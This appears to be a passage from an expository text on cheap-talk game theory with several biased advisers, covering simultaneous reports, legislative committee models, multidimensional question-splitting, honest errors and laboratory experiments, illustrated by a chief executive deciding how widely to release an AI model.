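Two advisers who are biased in the same direction can reveal everything if they report simultaneously. When both want more than the decision maker does, she only has to adopt the lower of their two reports, an observation that Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019) credit to Krishna and Morgan in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*.

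If the state is 0.50 and the chief engineer says 0.50, the head of sales cannot raise the decision by saying 0.60. He could lower it by saying 0.40, but he doesn't want to. The engineer is in the same position, so both tell the truth. When they spoke in turn, the head of sales could repeat the engineer's exaggerated figure, but simultaneous reports prevent this. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, reporting simultaneously could reduce the chief executive's expected loss from 0.0083 to zero, but only if she consults the second adviser, whom she did best to ignore when they spoke in turn.

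The beliefs behind this rule are plausible because both advisers have reason to exaggerate upwards, which makes the lower figure more credible. The rule also meets a condition that Meyer and colleagues call robustness, which means that if a small mistake makes the two reports differ slightly, the decision changes only slightly.

Misreporting is harder to deter when the advisers have opposing biases. Suppose the head of safety reports 0.40 and the head of product reports 0.50. If the state is 0.40, the head of product has exaggerated, and any decision between 0.40 and 0.567 would reward him for it. If the state is 0.50, the head of safety has understated, and any decision between 0.333 and 0.50 would reward him for it. To deter both, the chief executive must choose at most 0.333 or at least 0.567.

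When the advisers disagree by less, the decision maker must move even further from their reports. After reports of 0.49 and 0.50, she must choose at most 0.333 or at least 0.657. An honest error of 0.01 would therefore move the decision by about a sixth of the scale. Because she cannot commit to a rule, she must also believe that the state is at the point she chooses, although neither adviser reported a state near it. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief, as it did with the self-serving test.

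If she can hold such beliefs, full revelation is possible as long as the two biases add up to at most 1/2, the same limit as with a reply. Above that limit, for some disagreements near the middle of the scale, no decision would punish both advisers.

| Procedure | Loss with product and safety (1/12 and −1/12) | Loss with engineer and sales (1/40 and 1/9) |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | 0.0004 | 0.0083 |
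| In turn, with a reply | 0 | above 0 |
| At the same time | 0 | 0 |

These are again the best outcomes that Krishna and Morgan's constructions allow.

### Committees in a legislature

Political scientists had studied simultaneous reports with opposing biases more than a decade earlier. In 1989 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modelled a legislature that hears two committee members who both know the state. One wants a higher policy than the legislature does, and the other wants a lower policy by the same margin. Under the open rule, the version closest to the chief executive's problem, the legislature hears both members and may then choose any policy.

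Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that the legislature learns nothing from conflicting reports and then chooses the middle of the scale. Suppose the chief executive does the same, choosing 0.50 whenever the advisers disagree. If the state is 0.20, the head of product wants 0.283. He prefers an agreed 0.20 to 0.50, so he tells the truth. If the state is 0.40, he wants 0.483. He now prefers 0.50 to an agreed 0.40, so he disagrees. The head of safety also disagrees at states a little above the middle.

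The advisers thus reveal every state below 1/3 or above 2/3, and the chief executive chooses 1/2 for everything between. Her expected loss is (1/3)³/12 = 1/324, or about 0.003. That is one ninth of her loss with either adviser alone, and she needs no elaborate reasoning about who lied. But it is eight times the loss she could achieve by hearing them in turn, and the unrevealed middle range widens quickly with the bias, covering the whole scale at a bias of 1/4.

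Gilligan and Krehbiel also studied a closed rule, under which one member makes a proposal, the other comments, and the legislature can only accept the proposal or keep a fixed default. A company would be using a closed rule if its board, after hearing from the safety team, could only approve or reject the product team's release plan. They found that the closed rule draws out more information but lets the proposer tilt the policy his way. On balance, in their equilibria, the legislature's expected loss is lower under the open rule at a bias of 0.1 (0.005 against 0.007) and lower under the closed rule at a bias of 0.2 (0.019 against 0.043).

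Krishna and Morgan challenged this ranking in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001). They showed that the open rule can achieve full efficiency with two opposed members, while the closed rule always loses some information. Their result for the open rule differs from Gilligan and Krehbiel's only because of what the legislature believes after the members disagree. Gilligan and Krehbiel have it ignore both reports, while Krishna and Morgan have it draw whatever conclusion would best deter the member who lied.

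A third model, in Austen-Smith's *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (1993), compares referring a bill to two committees jointly with referring it to them one after the other. By Krishna and Morgan's account, he found that sequential referral is better, whereas in their own model only simultaneous reports can reveal everything. Simultaneous reports work in Krishna and Morgan's model because both advisers know the same state, so any mismatch proves that somebody lied. Austen-Smith's committees are imperfectly informed, and each may know something that the other doesn't. Two honest advisers who have seen different evidence will often disagree, and punishing them for it would be pointless.

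### What people did in the laboratory

Marco Battaglini, Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Wang tested the two committee models against each other in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2019). Their 320 main participants were students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the two-adviser version, participants played 30 rounds in randomly changing groups of three. Two advisers saw a number between 0 and 100 and sent their reports at the same time, and the third participant then chose a number. The advisers' biases were 10 and −10 in some sessions and 20 and −20 in others. Other participants played with a single adviser or under the closed rule.

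The table shows the results for the open rule on the scale from 0 to 1. The prediction for one adviser is the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

| | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, predicted loss | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| One adviser, observed | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Two advisers, Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Two advisers, Krishna and Morgan's prediction | 0 | 0 |
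| Two advisers, observed | 0.009 | 0.031 |

A second adviser reduced the average loss by 30 percent at the smaller bias and 20 percent at the larger one, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each average is based on only four independent groups or sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of this size. People with one adviser also learned far more than the theory predicts, so there was less to gain from adding a second.

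The advisers exaggerated heavily. In more than 95 percent of cases, the true number lay between the two reports. The average gap between reports was 48 at the smaller bias and 75 at the larger one. If the advisers had asked for what they wanted, the gaps would have been at most 20 and 40. Many advisers reported 0 or 100, and a pair of such reports could come from a wide range of true numbers.

Decision makers tended to average the two reports, and some seem to have ignored them. At the larger bias, they chose a number within half a point of 50 in 10.7 percent of rounds, although the state was that close to 50 in only 0.5 percent. They did this more often with two advisers than with one. Battaglini and colleagues call this the confusion effect, in which people who receive contradictory advice do what they would have done without any. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium the advisers never contradict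 each other, so this effect never arises.

The results fit Gilligan and Krehbiel's model better than Krishna and Morgan's. Losses more than tripled when the bias doubled, whereas full revelation would have kept them at zero. But the advisers' reports did not match either model closely. The results show what people do when nobody has told them how the decision maker will treat a disagreement, which is probably true of most real meetings. The main patterns held when a further 233 participants played variants of the game, some with the same partners throughout.

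The closed rule did no better. Decision makers got the proposer's favourite decision in 60 percent of rounds at the smaller bias, and their own favourite in 3 percent. Their average loss was 0.013, compared with 0.009 when they could choose freely, a difference of borderline statistical significance. At the larger bias the closed rule again looked worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

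### What to settle before the meeting

The chair needs to announce before the meeting who will speak when, whose reply will count, and what she will do if the advisers disagree, because each adviser decides what to say first based on what he expects to happen next.

If both advisers are biased in the same direction, she should ask them for written figures at the same time and use the one that goes less far in that direction. They must not compare figures first, because the chief engineer and the head of sales would both gain from agreeing to exaggerate by any amount less than 0.05, which is twice the engineer's bias.

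When two advisers lean opposite ways, hearing them in turn seems better, even though simultaneous reports do better in theory. The second speaker has heard the first figure and can repeat it exactly, so small mismatches don't arise by accident. An extremist should go first. Between two moderates, the less biased one should go second, unless the chair cares much more about errors at one end of the scale. For a release decision with equally biased advisers, that means hearing the safety adviser first. The chair should let the first speaker reply only if she trusts herself to disregard a reply that merely defends his own figure.

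The laboratory results suggest that a chair with no plan for a disagreement will end up near the middle. If she intends to ignore conflicting reports, she can choose a fallback decision in advance. By Gilligan and Krehbiel's arithmetic, with biases of 1/12 any fallback between 1/6 and 5/6 can work, but she cannot tell states apart in the third of the scale around it. A fallback of 1/6 keeps the release small whenever the advisers disagree, but she can no longer tell a model that the company should withhold from one fit for a release of up to 1/3. A fallback of 5/6 lets her learn every state below 2/3, but a single honest mistake about a dangerous model could lead to a wide release.

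## Asking each adviser a different question

In all the procedures above, both advisers answer the same question, so the chief executive has to decide what to believe when their answers conflict. If a decision has several parts, she can instead ask each adviser about a different part. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when a decision has two or more dimensions, two advisers can in general reveal the whole state, however large their biases. The method lets each adviser move the decision only in a direction in which he has no stake.

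Suppose releasing a model involves two choices, the breadth of access and the strictness of monitoring, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Monitoring of 0 means nobody checks what customers do with the model, and 1 means the company reviews every use. The state is now a pair of numbers, so (0.3, 0.5) means the right access is 0.3 and the right monitoring is 0.5. A bias is also a pair, and each person's loss is the sum of the squared misses on the two scales.

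### Advisers with one stake each

In this example, the head of product has a bias of (1, 0), so he always wants as much access as possible but agrees with the chief executive about monitoring. The head of safety has a bias of (0, 1), so he always wants the strictest monitoring but agrees with her about access. Each is an extremist on one scale, so she would learn nothing by asking him about that scale.

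She therefore asks each adviser about the scale on which the other is biased. The head of safety tells her how broad access should be, the head of product tells her how strict monitoring should be, and she adopts both figures.

Suppose that the state is (0.3, 0.5) and the head of safety truthfully says 0.3. If the head of product answers *m*, the decision is (0.3, *m*). He wants (1.3, 0.5), so his loss is

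(0.3 − 1.3)² + (*m* − 0.5)² = 1 + (*m* − 0.5)².

The loss of 1 comes from access, which he can't change. The rest of his loss is smallest when *m* is 0.5, so he tells the truth. The same reasoning applies to the head of safety, with the scales exchanged.

The advisers answer different questions, so their answers cannot contradict each other, and the chief executive no longer needs a belief about who lied. That need was the weak point of the self-serving test and of simultaneous reports. An honest error of 0.01 in one answer changes the decision by only 0.01. Battaglini's 1999 working paper, an earlier version of the article, also shows that the equilibrium survives a small chance that either adviser has misread the state completely.

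The two advisers could both gain from a joint lie. If the head of safety said 0.8 for access and the head of product said 1 for monitoring, each would lose 0.5 instead of 1. But with access at 0.8, the head of product could reduce his loss to 0.25 by telling the truth about monitoring, and the head of safety has the same reason to break the agreement. Battaglini proves that with squared losses no such agreement holds. The rule of adopting the lower of two like-minded advisers' figures does not rule out such agreements.

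Advisers left to themselves tend to argue about whatever they have a stake in. Battaglini takes an example from Austen-Smith, the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules presented a great deal of evidence on health and the environment but said almost nothing about the economy. Their opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. The debate still brought out a good deal of information, but dividing the questions as described here would have required the House to ask the environmentalists about jobs and the car makers about health.

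### Advisers with a stake in both dimensions

A head of safety may well want narrower access as well as stricter monitoring. Suppose his bias is (−1, 1), while the head of product's is still (1, 0). If the chief executive asks the head of safety about access, he will now say 0 whatever the state is. The direction in which he has no stake runs diagonally across the two scales, because if access and monitoring rise together by the same small amount, he loses on access about as much as he gains on monitoring.

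She can use this by tying monitoring to the head of safety's answer. She still asks him for the right access, but each 0.1 he adds to access now also adds 0.1 to monitoring. She asks the head of product how much higher monitoring should be than access. If the head of safety says *a* and the head of product says *d*, she sets access to *a* and monitoring to *a* + *d*.

When the state is (0.3, 0.5), the honest answers are 0.3 and 0.2. The head of product tells the truth because a different figure would change only monitoring, and he agrees with her about monitoring. The head of safety wants (−0.7, 1.5), and the table shows what happens if he gives a figure that is too high or too low.

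| Head of safety says | Decision | His loss on access | His loss on monitoring | His total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.81 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.21 | 0.81 | 2.02 |

Each adviser's answer moves the decision along a line at right angles to his bias. The right decision is the point on that line closest to the decision he wants. If the head of safety's bias were (−1, 2), for instance, the chief executive would add 0.1 to monitoring for every 0.2 he added to access.

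She has to know the direction of each bias, but its size makes no difference. A head of safety with a bias of (−0.1, 0.1) would get the same question as one with a bias of (−1, 1). Neither adviser needs to know how strongly the other is biased. But Battaglini points out that everyone has to know the directions, because the questions depend on them.

The advisers should answer at the same time unless their biases are at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are. Suppose the head of product speaks first and says 0 instead of 0.2. The head of safety hears this and expects monitoring to be laxer than he wants, so he raises his own figure from 0.3 to 0.4 to compensate. The decision is then (0.4, 0.4). The head of product has gained access and given up little on monitoring, and his loss falls from 1 to 0.82. When the biases are at right angles, neither adviser's best answer depends on the other's,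 so the order doesn't matter.

### When the advisers are exact opposites

The method fails if the two biases lie on the same line. Suppose the head of product wants more access and less monitoring, with a bias of (1, −1), and the head of safety's bias is (−1, 1). Both are neutral about raising access and monitoring by the same amount, so the chief executive can get an honest answer about that from either of them. But neither is neutral about how much higher monitoring should be than access, so she can't get an honest answer about that from either.

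On that remaining question, she again has two advisers with opposing biases on a single scale. She could still use the self-serving test if their biases were moderate, but with biases this large, the crossfire effect would keep her from learning anything more.

Two advisers are therefore more useful to her when they care about different things than when they want opposite things. Suppose she already hears a head of product with a bias of (1, 0), and the two parts of the state are independent and evenly spread over their scales. If the second adviser has a bias of (−1, 0), she would not learn the right access, and her expected loss would be 1/12. If the second adviser's bias is (0, 1), her expected loss could be zero. Asking each adviser a different question also fails when both are biased in the same direction, but she can then have them report simultaneously and adopt the less exaggerated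 report.

Battaglini's result also changed a prediction about legislatures. According to the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, a principle of these models was that a legislature learns less from a committee the more extreme the committee's preferences are. Many observers of the US Congress thought its committees held unusually strong preferences, which made it hard to explain them as sources of information. In Battaglini's model, extreme committees can still be informative, provided their members' interests point in different directions.

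In theory, the biases need only be slightly off the same line. But when they are almost on the same line, small mistakes do a lot of damage. With biases of (1, 0) and (−1, 0.01), the head of safety is neutral only if every 0.01 added to access comes with 1 added to monitoring. If he misjudged the right access by 0.01, he would move monitoring from one end of its scale to the other.

### When one answer gives away another

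The split assumes that an adviser's answer about monitoring affects only monitoring. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objected that information about one dimension often reveals something about another, and showed that this limits what an adviser can communicate.

To see the problem, suppose the chief executive hears only the head of product and asks him about monitoring, on which they agree. If models that need strict monitoring usually also deserve narrow access, she will restrict access when he gives a high figure. He cares a great deal about access, so he will give whichever figure leads her to allow the most. Levy and Razin's earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argues that when the conflict is large enough, a single adviser can typically convey nothing. He can convey something in equilibrium only under special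 assumptions, which a small change in the distribution of states or in the direction of his bias would upset.

In Battaglini's model, a second adviser solves this problem by reporting exactly what the right access is. Once the chief executive knows that, nothing the head of product says about monitoring can change her mind about access. Levy and Razin observe that this solution depends on both advisers having exactly the same information.

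Suppose instead that the head of safety is a little unsure about access. The chief executive then has reason to treat the monitoring figure as further evidence about access, and might lower access by 0.01 for each 0.1 of monitoring that the head of product recommends. If she took his figure at face value, he would understate the right monitoring by about 0.1 with a bias of 1, but by only about 0.01 with a bias of 0.1. The size of his bias therefore matters again when his answer to one question affects her decision on the other. If she corrected for the understatement, he would understate further, as a single adviser on a single scale would.

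A chief executive who has only one adviser, or cannot stop the leak, may still be able to ask for a ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) showed in *Comparative cheap talk* that an expert can credibly rank several issues under fairly simple conditions, because he cannot exaggerate all of them at once. Suppose the head of product must say which of two models deserves wider access, and he wants the same amount of excess access for both. If the right points are independent and evenly spread, the chief executive gives 2/3 to the model he ranks higher and 1/3 to the other. He ranks them honestly however large his bias is, and her expected loss over the two models falls from 1/6 to 1/9. The method relies on the two models being similar and on his bias being about equally large for both.

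### When some decisions are impossible

Battaglini's general result also assumes that the possible decisions have no limits in any direction. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) studied decisions with limits in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. She splits the questions between them, asking the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education.

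If the answers add up to more than the budget, she knows that somebody has lied, but not who. She still has to choose an affordable budget, and one of the analysts may gain by causing the clash unless her choice is bad for both. The questions were split so that she wouldn't need beliefs about contradictory reports, but a budget limit makes those beliefs necessary again.

In this case, giving everything to healthcare works. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the biases are very large, full revelation is possible only if some available decision is the worst for both advisers. The decision maker can then threaten to choose it whenever the reports are inconsistent. That would be a drastic response to a small arithmetic error, but Meyer and colleagues show that whenever such a decision exists, a milder response to small mismatches can also keep both advisers honest.

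On the release scales, advisers with biases of (1, 0) and (0, 1) share the same worst decision, no access and no monitoring. The decision maker would never need to threaten them with it, because any pair of answers describes a possible release. Advisers with biases of (1, 0) and (−1, 1) don't share a worst decision, because the head of product most dislikes no access and the head of safety most dislikes full access with no monitoring.

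The diagonal question therefore can't work for every state on these scales. Suppose the right decision is full access with no monitoring. The head of safety prefers every other possible decision to this one, so the chief executive will reach it only if the head of product's answer determines the decision regardless of what the head of safety says. But then the head of product gains by giving the same answer when the right access is only 0.9. If biases are large enough to rule out full revelation in this way, further rounds of discussion don't restore it.

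Full revelation is still possible if the biases are small enough. On the release scales, Ambrus and Takahashi's general condition is met if the lengths of the two biases add up to no more than about 0.71, as they do for biases of (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0.2). But because these two advisers are biased in opposite directions on access, the chief executive would again have to react sharply to some very small disagreements, even if both biases were tiny.

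If the advisers' biases do not oppose each other on any scale, she can ask both advisers about every scale. For example, if each wants at least as much access and at least as much monitoring as she does, she can adopt the lower of their two figures on each scale, as she would with two like-minded advisers on a single scale.

Ambrus and Takahashi show a weaker but more general result. Under mild conditions, two advisers can convey at least some information however large their biases are, as long as the biases are not exact opposites.

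### Two experiments

Two groups of economists have tested whether people can divide a decision between advisers in this way. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) used a state that was left or right on one dimension and up or down on the other, which gave four equally likely combinations. Two advisers saw the state and sent recommendations at the same time, and a third participant, the decision maker, then chose one of the four combinations. The advisers' favourite choices differed from hers, but one adviser shared her ranking of left and right if the other adviser fixed up or down, and the other shared her ranking of up and down if the first fixed left or right.

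Decision makers generally identified the state more often with two advisers than with one. Asking each adviser about a different dimension worked well when an adviser agreed with the decision maker on the dimension he was asked about, whatever the other adviser did. It worked less well when his agreement depended on the other adviser telling the truth, as it does in Battaglini's argument.

Advisers who could each recommend a full combination often contradicted each other. When Lai and colleagues limited each adviser to his own dimension, decision makers followed the advice almost every time, and the advisers told the truth much more often.

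In another game, Lai and colleagues removed one of the four combinations, so that the advisers' two answers could together point to an impossible one. Participants followed the fully revealing equilibrium less often. Decision makers who received an impossible pair of answers did not respond in the way that would have kept the advisers honest. This supports Ambrus and Takahashi's worry that such equilibria rest on beliefs that people don't hold.

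In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) used a much larger problem, with 129,600 equally likely states. Each state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles, and since a circle has no ends, no pair of answers was impossible. Both advisers recommended a full pair of points. In one version, each adviser was biased on only one circle. In two others, Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases so that each adviser was biased on both.

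When each adviser had a single stake, just under a quarter of decision makers' choices matched the state exactly and many more came close, which is a good result with so many possible answers. When the biases were rotated, the results no longer matched full revelation, and decision makers extracted less information the further they were rotated.

Most advisers behaved in much the same way in every version, exaggerating in the direction of their own interest, so they did not cause the difference. A decision maker who knows these directions can work out the true state from their recommendations. Suppose the biases are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the advisers recommend (0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.6). The recommendations differ by 0.3 on the first scale, which is the sum of the two exaggerations, and by 0.1 on the second, which is the difference between them. The exaggerations are therefore 0.2 and 0.1,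 and the state is (0.3, 0.5).

Decision makers didn't make this calculation. They treated the two circles as separate problems and ignored what a gap on one implied about the other. Within each circle, they reacted sensibly to the biases. When the advisers leaned opposite ways, decision makers averaged the recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased adviser. When both leaned the same way, decision makers often took the recommendation that seemed least exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount. These habits happen to give the right answer when each adviser is biased on only one circle, because the decision maker can then follow the unbiased adviser on each.

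Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever frames a debate could arrange the issues so that each adviser has a stake in only one. Lai and colleagues' results support this, but in their games the experimenters had already found the dimensions on which each adviser could be trusted, which a chief executive has to do herself.

### Splitting a release question

The chief executive can begin by listing what each adviser gains or loses from each part of the decision. She may find that their biases don't divide neatly between access and monitoring. Strict monitoring can drive customers away, so the head of product probably wants less of it, and the head of safety probably wants narrower access too. Their biases would then be nearly exact opposites, and she would do better to change the question or replace one of the advisers.

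She might change the question by first deciding how much monitoring customers will notice, then asking the head of product only which uses the company should monitor. She might change an adviser by consulting a privacy officer who objects to monitoring but has no stake in the number of customers. She could then ask the privacy officer about access and the head of product about monitoring, but this is useful only if the privacy officer knows enough about the test results to answer.

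The two advisers should each give one figure, in writing and at the same time. If the question has to be diagonal, the chief executive should set out beforehand how she will combine the figures, because the experiments suggest that she won't work this out from two full recommendations. She should also decide on access before she reads the answer on monitoring. If she then wants to change access because of that answer, she is using it as evidence about something the adviser has a stake in, and he will learn to anticipate this.

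The chief executive can also compare the monitoring that the head of product recommended for past releases when access was already decided with what he recommended for similar models when it was still undecided. If he consistently recommended less monitoring when access was undecided, he is probably using the question about monitoring to argue for access. Another warning sign is a set of answers that the company could not carry out together, such as broad access with more monitoring than its staff could handle. In that case, at least one adviser has made a mistake or is trying to influence a decision that the chief executive did not ask him about.

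## Reading reports from advisers who err or hide their leanings

The procedures that reveal the most assume that neither adviser makes mistakes, that everyone knows both biases, and that both advisers know the same fact. In a real company, two people who read the same test results will often arrive at slightly different figures. An adviser may be more biased than his colleagues suspect, and product and safety staff study different things. So when two reports differ, the chief executive has to consider several explanations besides a lie.

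### Honest mistakes

Suppose the right point on the release scale is 0.50 and the head of safety speaks first. He misreads a result and honestly reports 0.49. The head of product read it correctly and wants 0.583. Under the self-serving test, with biases of 1/12 and −1/12, the mistake has the same effect as a lie of that size, and the head of product proposes 0.657. The chief executive adopts this proposal, so a mistake of 0.01 leads to an error of 0.157. Her loss on this decision is 0.025, almost as much as she would lose on average if she heard only the head of product.

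The table shows the decision for other mistakes by the head of safety when the right point is 0.50.

| Head of safety says | Decision | Error in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.583 | 0.083 too high |
| 0.45 | 0.617 | 0.117 too high |
| 0.49 | 0.657 | 0.157 too high |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 too high |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 too high |

When a figure is too low, the smallest mistakes do the most damage. The head of product agrees if the head of safety's figure is too high, because the mistake either moves the decision toward what he wants or hurts him less than objecting would.

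The result is much the same if the head of safety is right and the head of product is wrong. If the head of product believes the state is 0.51 and hears 0.50, he proposes 0.667. The decision jumps whenever his reading is higher than the head of safety's, which would happen about half the time if both made small, independent errors.

The jump goes in the direction the second speaker leans. If the head of product spoke first and mistakenly proposed 0.51, the head of safety would propose 0.343, and the release would be too narrow by 0.157. A chief executive who mainly fears releasing a dangerous model does better to hear safety first if her advisers never err. If they often make small errors, she may do better to hear product first, so that their errors restrict a model too much instead of too little.

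### Why harsh responses stop working

The chief executive would not respond this way for long. When advisers never err, they never disagree in equilibrium, so she can interpret a disagreement in whatever way best deters lying. Once they make honest mistakes, disagreements happen regularly and she can learn what they usually mean. After hearing 0.49 and then 0.657 a few times, she would find that the right point had been close to 0.49. She would then stop adopting the higher figure, and the head of safety could understate on purpose.

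Allowing a margin for error doesn't solve the problem. She could require a proposal to be 0.227 above the first figure instead of 0.167, so that errors of less than 0.03 would not provoke an objection. But the head of safety would then understate by 0.03 every time. If she learned to add 0.03 back, he would understate by more.

Ambrus and Lu (2013) point out in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* that simultaneous reports have the same weakness. Suppose each adviser independently sees a random number instead of the state in one hearing out of a hundred. Two honest advisers will then disagree in about 2 percent of hearings. If the chief executive expects honesty and hears 0.30 from one and 0.60 from the other, each is equally likely to have misread, so her best decision is about 0.45. The head of product can exploit this. When the state is 0.40 and the other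 adviser reports it honestly, he can report 0.567 to move the midpoint to the 0.483 he wants. Ambrus and Lu cite Battaglini's proof that no fully revealing equilibrium survives errors of this kind when the advisers have opposing biases on a single scale.

### A bias she has misjudged

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but the head of product's bias is 1/6 and the chief executive believes it is 1/12. The state is 0.50, so the head of product wants 0.667. The head of safety truthfully reports 0.50. The chief executive accepts any proposal at least 1/6 above that first figure, because she thinks an adviser with a bias of 1/12 could not gain from it. The head of product proposes 0.667, and she accepts.

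If this happened at every state below 5/6, her expected loss would be about 0.023, compared with 0.003 if the test had used the correct bias.

A much smaller misjudgment is enough to cause trouble. If his bias were 0.09, he would want 0.59 and would still prefer 0.667 to 0.50, so he would object to the truth. Overestimating his bias does less harm. If his bias were 0.05 and she believed it was 0.083, the head of safety could understate by up to 0.033 before the head of product would object. The decision would then be at most 0.033 too low, instead of 0.167 too high. So when she is unsure of the second speaker's bias, she should assume a value near the high end of what seems plausible, although this widens the range at the end of the scale where she can't tell states apart.

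The head of safety may know the head of product better than the chief executive does. If he expects the head of product to turn a truthful 0.50 into 0.667, he can report 0.59 instead, which he prefers to 0.667. The lowest proposal that passes is then 0.757. The head of product likes that less than 0.59, so he agrees to 0.59. The chief executive sees two opposed advisers agree on a figure that both know is too high.

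Meyer and colleagues note that when a decision lies on a single scale and the decision-maker can't put a limit on the size of the biases, she can't get two opposed advisers to reveal everything they know. Suppose the head of safety reports 0.40 and the head of product reports 0.50. Any decision above 0.40 might reward the head of product for exaggerating, and any decision below 0.50 might reward the head of safety for understating, so no decision is sure to deter both. If both advisers lean upwards, she can keep them honest, however large their biases are, by adopting the lower of their simultaneous reports.

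### When each adviser knows a different part

The head of product may know only how useful a model is, and the head of safety only how dangerous it is. McGee and Yang (2013), in *Cheap talk with two senders and complementary information*, study this kind of decision using the example of a chief executive choosing the size of a factory. The marketing manager knows the demand for the product, the production manager knows the cost of making it, and the right size is a measure of demand multiplied by a measure of efficiency.

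Suppose the right point on the release scale is a model's usefulness multiplied by its safety, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A model with usefulness 0.8 and safety 0.5 should then get a release of 0.4. Both advisers report at the same time. One wants a release 1/12 above the right point, and the other wants one 1/12 below it.

If both advisers were unbiased, the chief executive's expected loss would be 0.028 after hearing only the head of product and zero after hearing both. This reduction comes from pooling information, a benefit Krishna and Morgan left out of their model, and it does not depend on the direction of the advisers' biases.

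With biases of 1/12, each adviser can say only "low" or "high" about the part he knows.

| Whom she hears | Where the head of product divides "low" from "high" usefulness | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.049 |
| Head of product | 0.17 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.026 |

The head of product's report becomes more informative when the head of safety is heard too, because his dividing line moves closer to the middle. If the head of safety says nothing, the chief executive assumes a safety of 0.5, so the head of product would want to exaggerate usefulness by 1/6 to raise the release by 1/12. If she does report, the chief executive multiplies usefulness by either 0.39 or 0.89, depending on her report. The same exaggeration would then raise the release by 0.07 or 0.15, and the head of product doesn't know which. With squared losses he dislikes that uncertainty, so he would rather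 exaggerate by only about 0.14. McGee and Yang prove that the more one adviser reveals, the more the other will.

Only the sizes of the biases matter here. A head of safety biased by 1/12 toward a wider release would draw his line at the other end of the safety scale, but he would convey just as much information. Opposing biases offer no special advantage here because neither adviser has seen the other's evidence, so neither can check the other. For each part, the chief executive should look for the least biased person who knows it.

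The effect depends on how the parts combine. If the right release were the sum of the two parts, each adviser's report would be just as informative whatever the other said. If the advisers' knowledge overlaps, the effect can reverse. McGee and Yang cite models in which two advisers each have imperfect evidence on the same question. There, the more one adviser reveals, the less the decision maker responds to the other, who then has less reason to be precise.

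### Making every pair of reports possible

Ambrus and Lu handle mistakes by arranging the reports so that every combination is possible. The decision maker divides the scale into many short cells and labels each with two numbers. One adviser reports the first number and the other reports the second. Either number alone gives little information, but together they identify a cell.

Here is their arrangement with 16 cells, where the head of safety reports the first number and the head of product the second.

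| Part of the scale | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | Fourth cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 |

Suppose the biases are 0.05 and −0.05 and the state is 0.30. Both advisers then do best by telling the truth. If they do, the head of safety reports 1, the head of product reports 2, and the chief executive chooses the middle of that cell, 0.281. The head of product wants 0.35, but given the head of safety's report, the only higher decisions he can bring about are 0.531 and 0.781, and both are further from 0.35 than 0.281 is. The head of safety wants 0.25, but the only lower decision he can bring about is 0.094, which is further from 0.25 than 0.281 is.

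The labels work because two cells that share a number are always at least three cells apart, so an adviser who lies moves the decision much further than he wants. The scale must be long relative to the biases. With biases of 1/12, some of the cells the head of safety can choose between are only three cells apart, so he would sometimes lie unless the release scale were about a third longer. The head of product's choices are always four cells apart, so he would still tell the truth if the head of safety did. Ambrus and Lu prove that the cells can be as short as the decision maker likes if the scale is long enough, and that the equilibrium still holds if each adviser has a small enough chance of seeing a random number instead of the state.

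Small misreadings, however, can lead the chief executive to the wrong choice when the state is near a boundary between cells. At a state of 0.3125, where two cells meet, the head of safety might read slightly less and report 1 while the head of product reads slightly more and reports 3. The chief executive would then choose 0.531. If their readings differ by 0.01, a boundary will fall between them in about 15 percent of hearings. Advisers who see a result near a boundary also have reason to second-guess what the other will say, and Ambrus and Lu show that this can make the whole arrangement break down.

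They offer two remedies, and neither would be easy to use. In one, an impartial mediator collects both reports privately. If the reports are too far apart for both to be honest, he passes on a random message that may lead to an extreme decision. The scale must have no ends, so that the threat can be unlimited. In the other, one adviser first announces the boundaries between cells, choosing them so that the other adviser's reading is sure to fall in the same cell as his own. Both then report their numbers. This works if the scale is long enough, but only for some patterns of error, which everyone has to know.

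### What survives small errors

A company's advisers are more likely to make small errors that nobody can describe precisely. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) studies which equilibria survive such errors, even if the people involved disagree about what form the errors take. He finds that full revelation is then impossible. Unless the biases shrink, a longer scale or more advisers won't bring the decision maker arbitrarily close to it.

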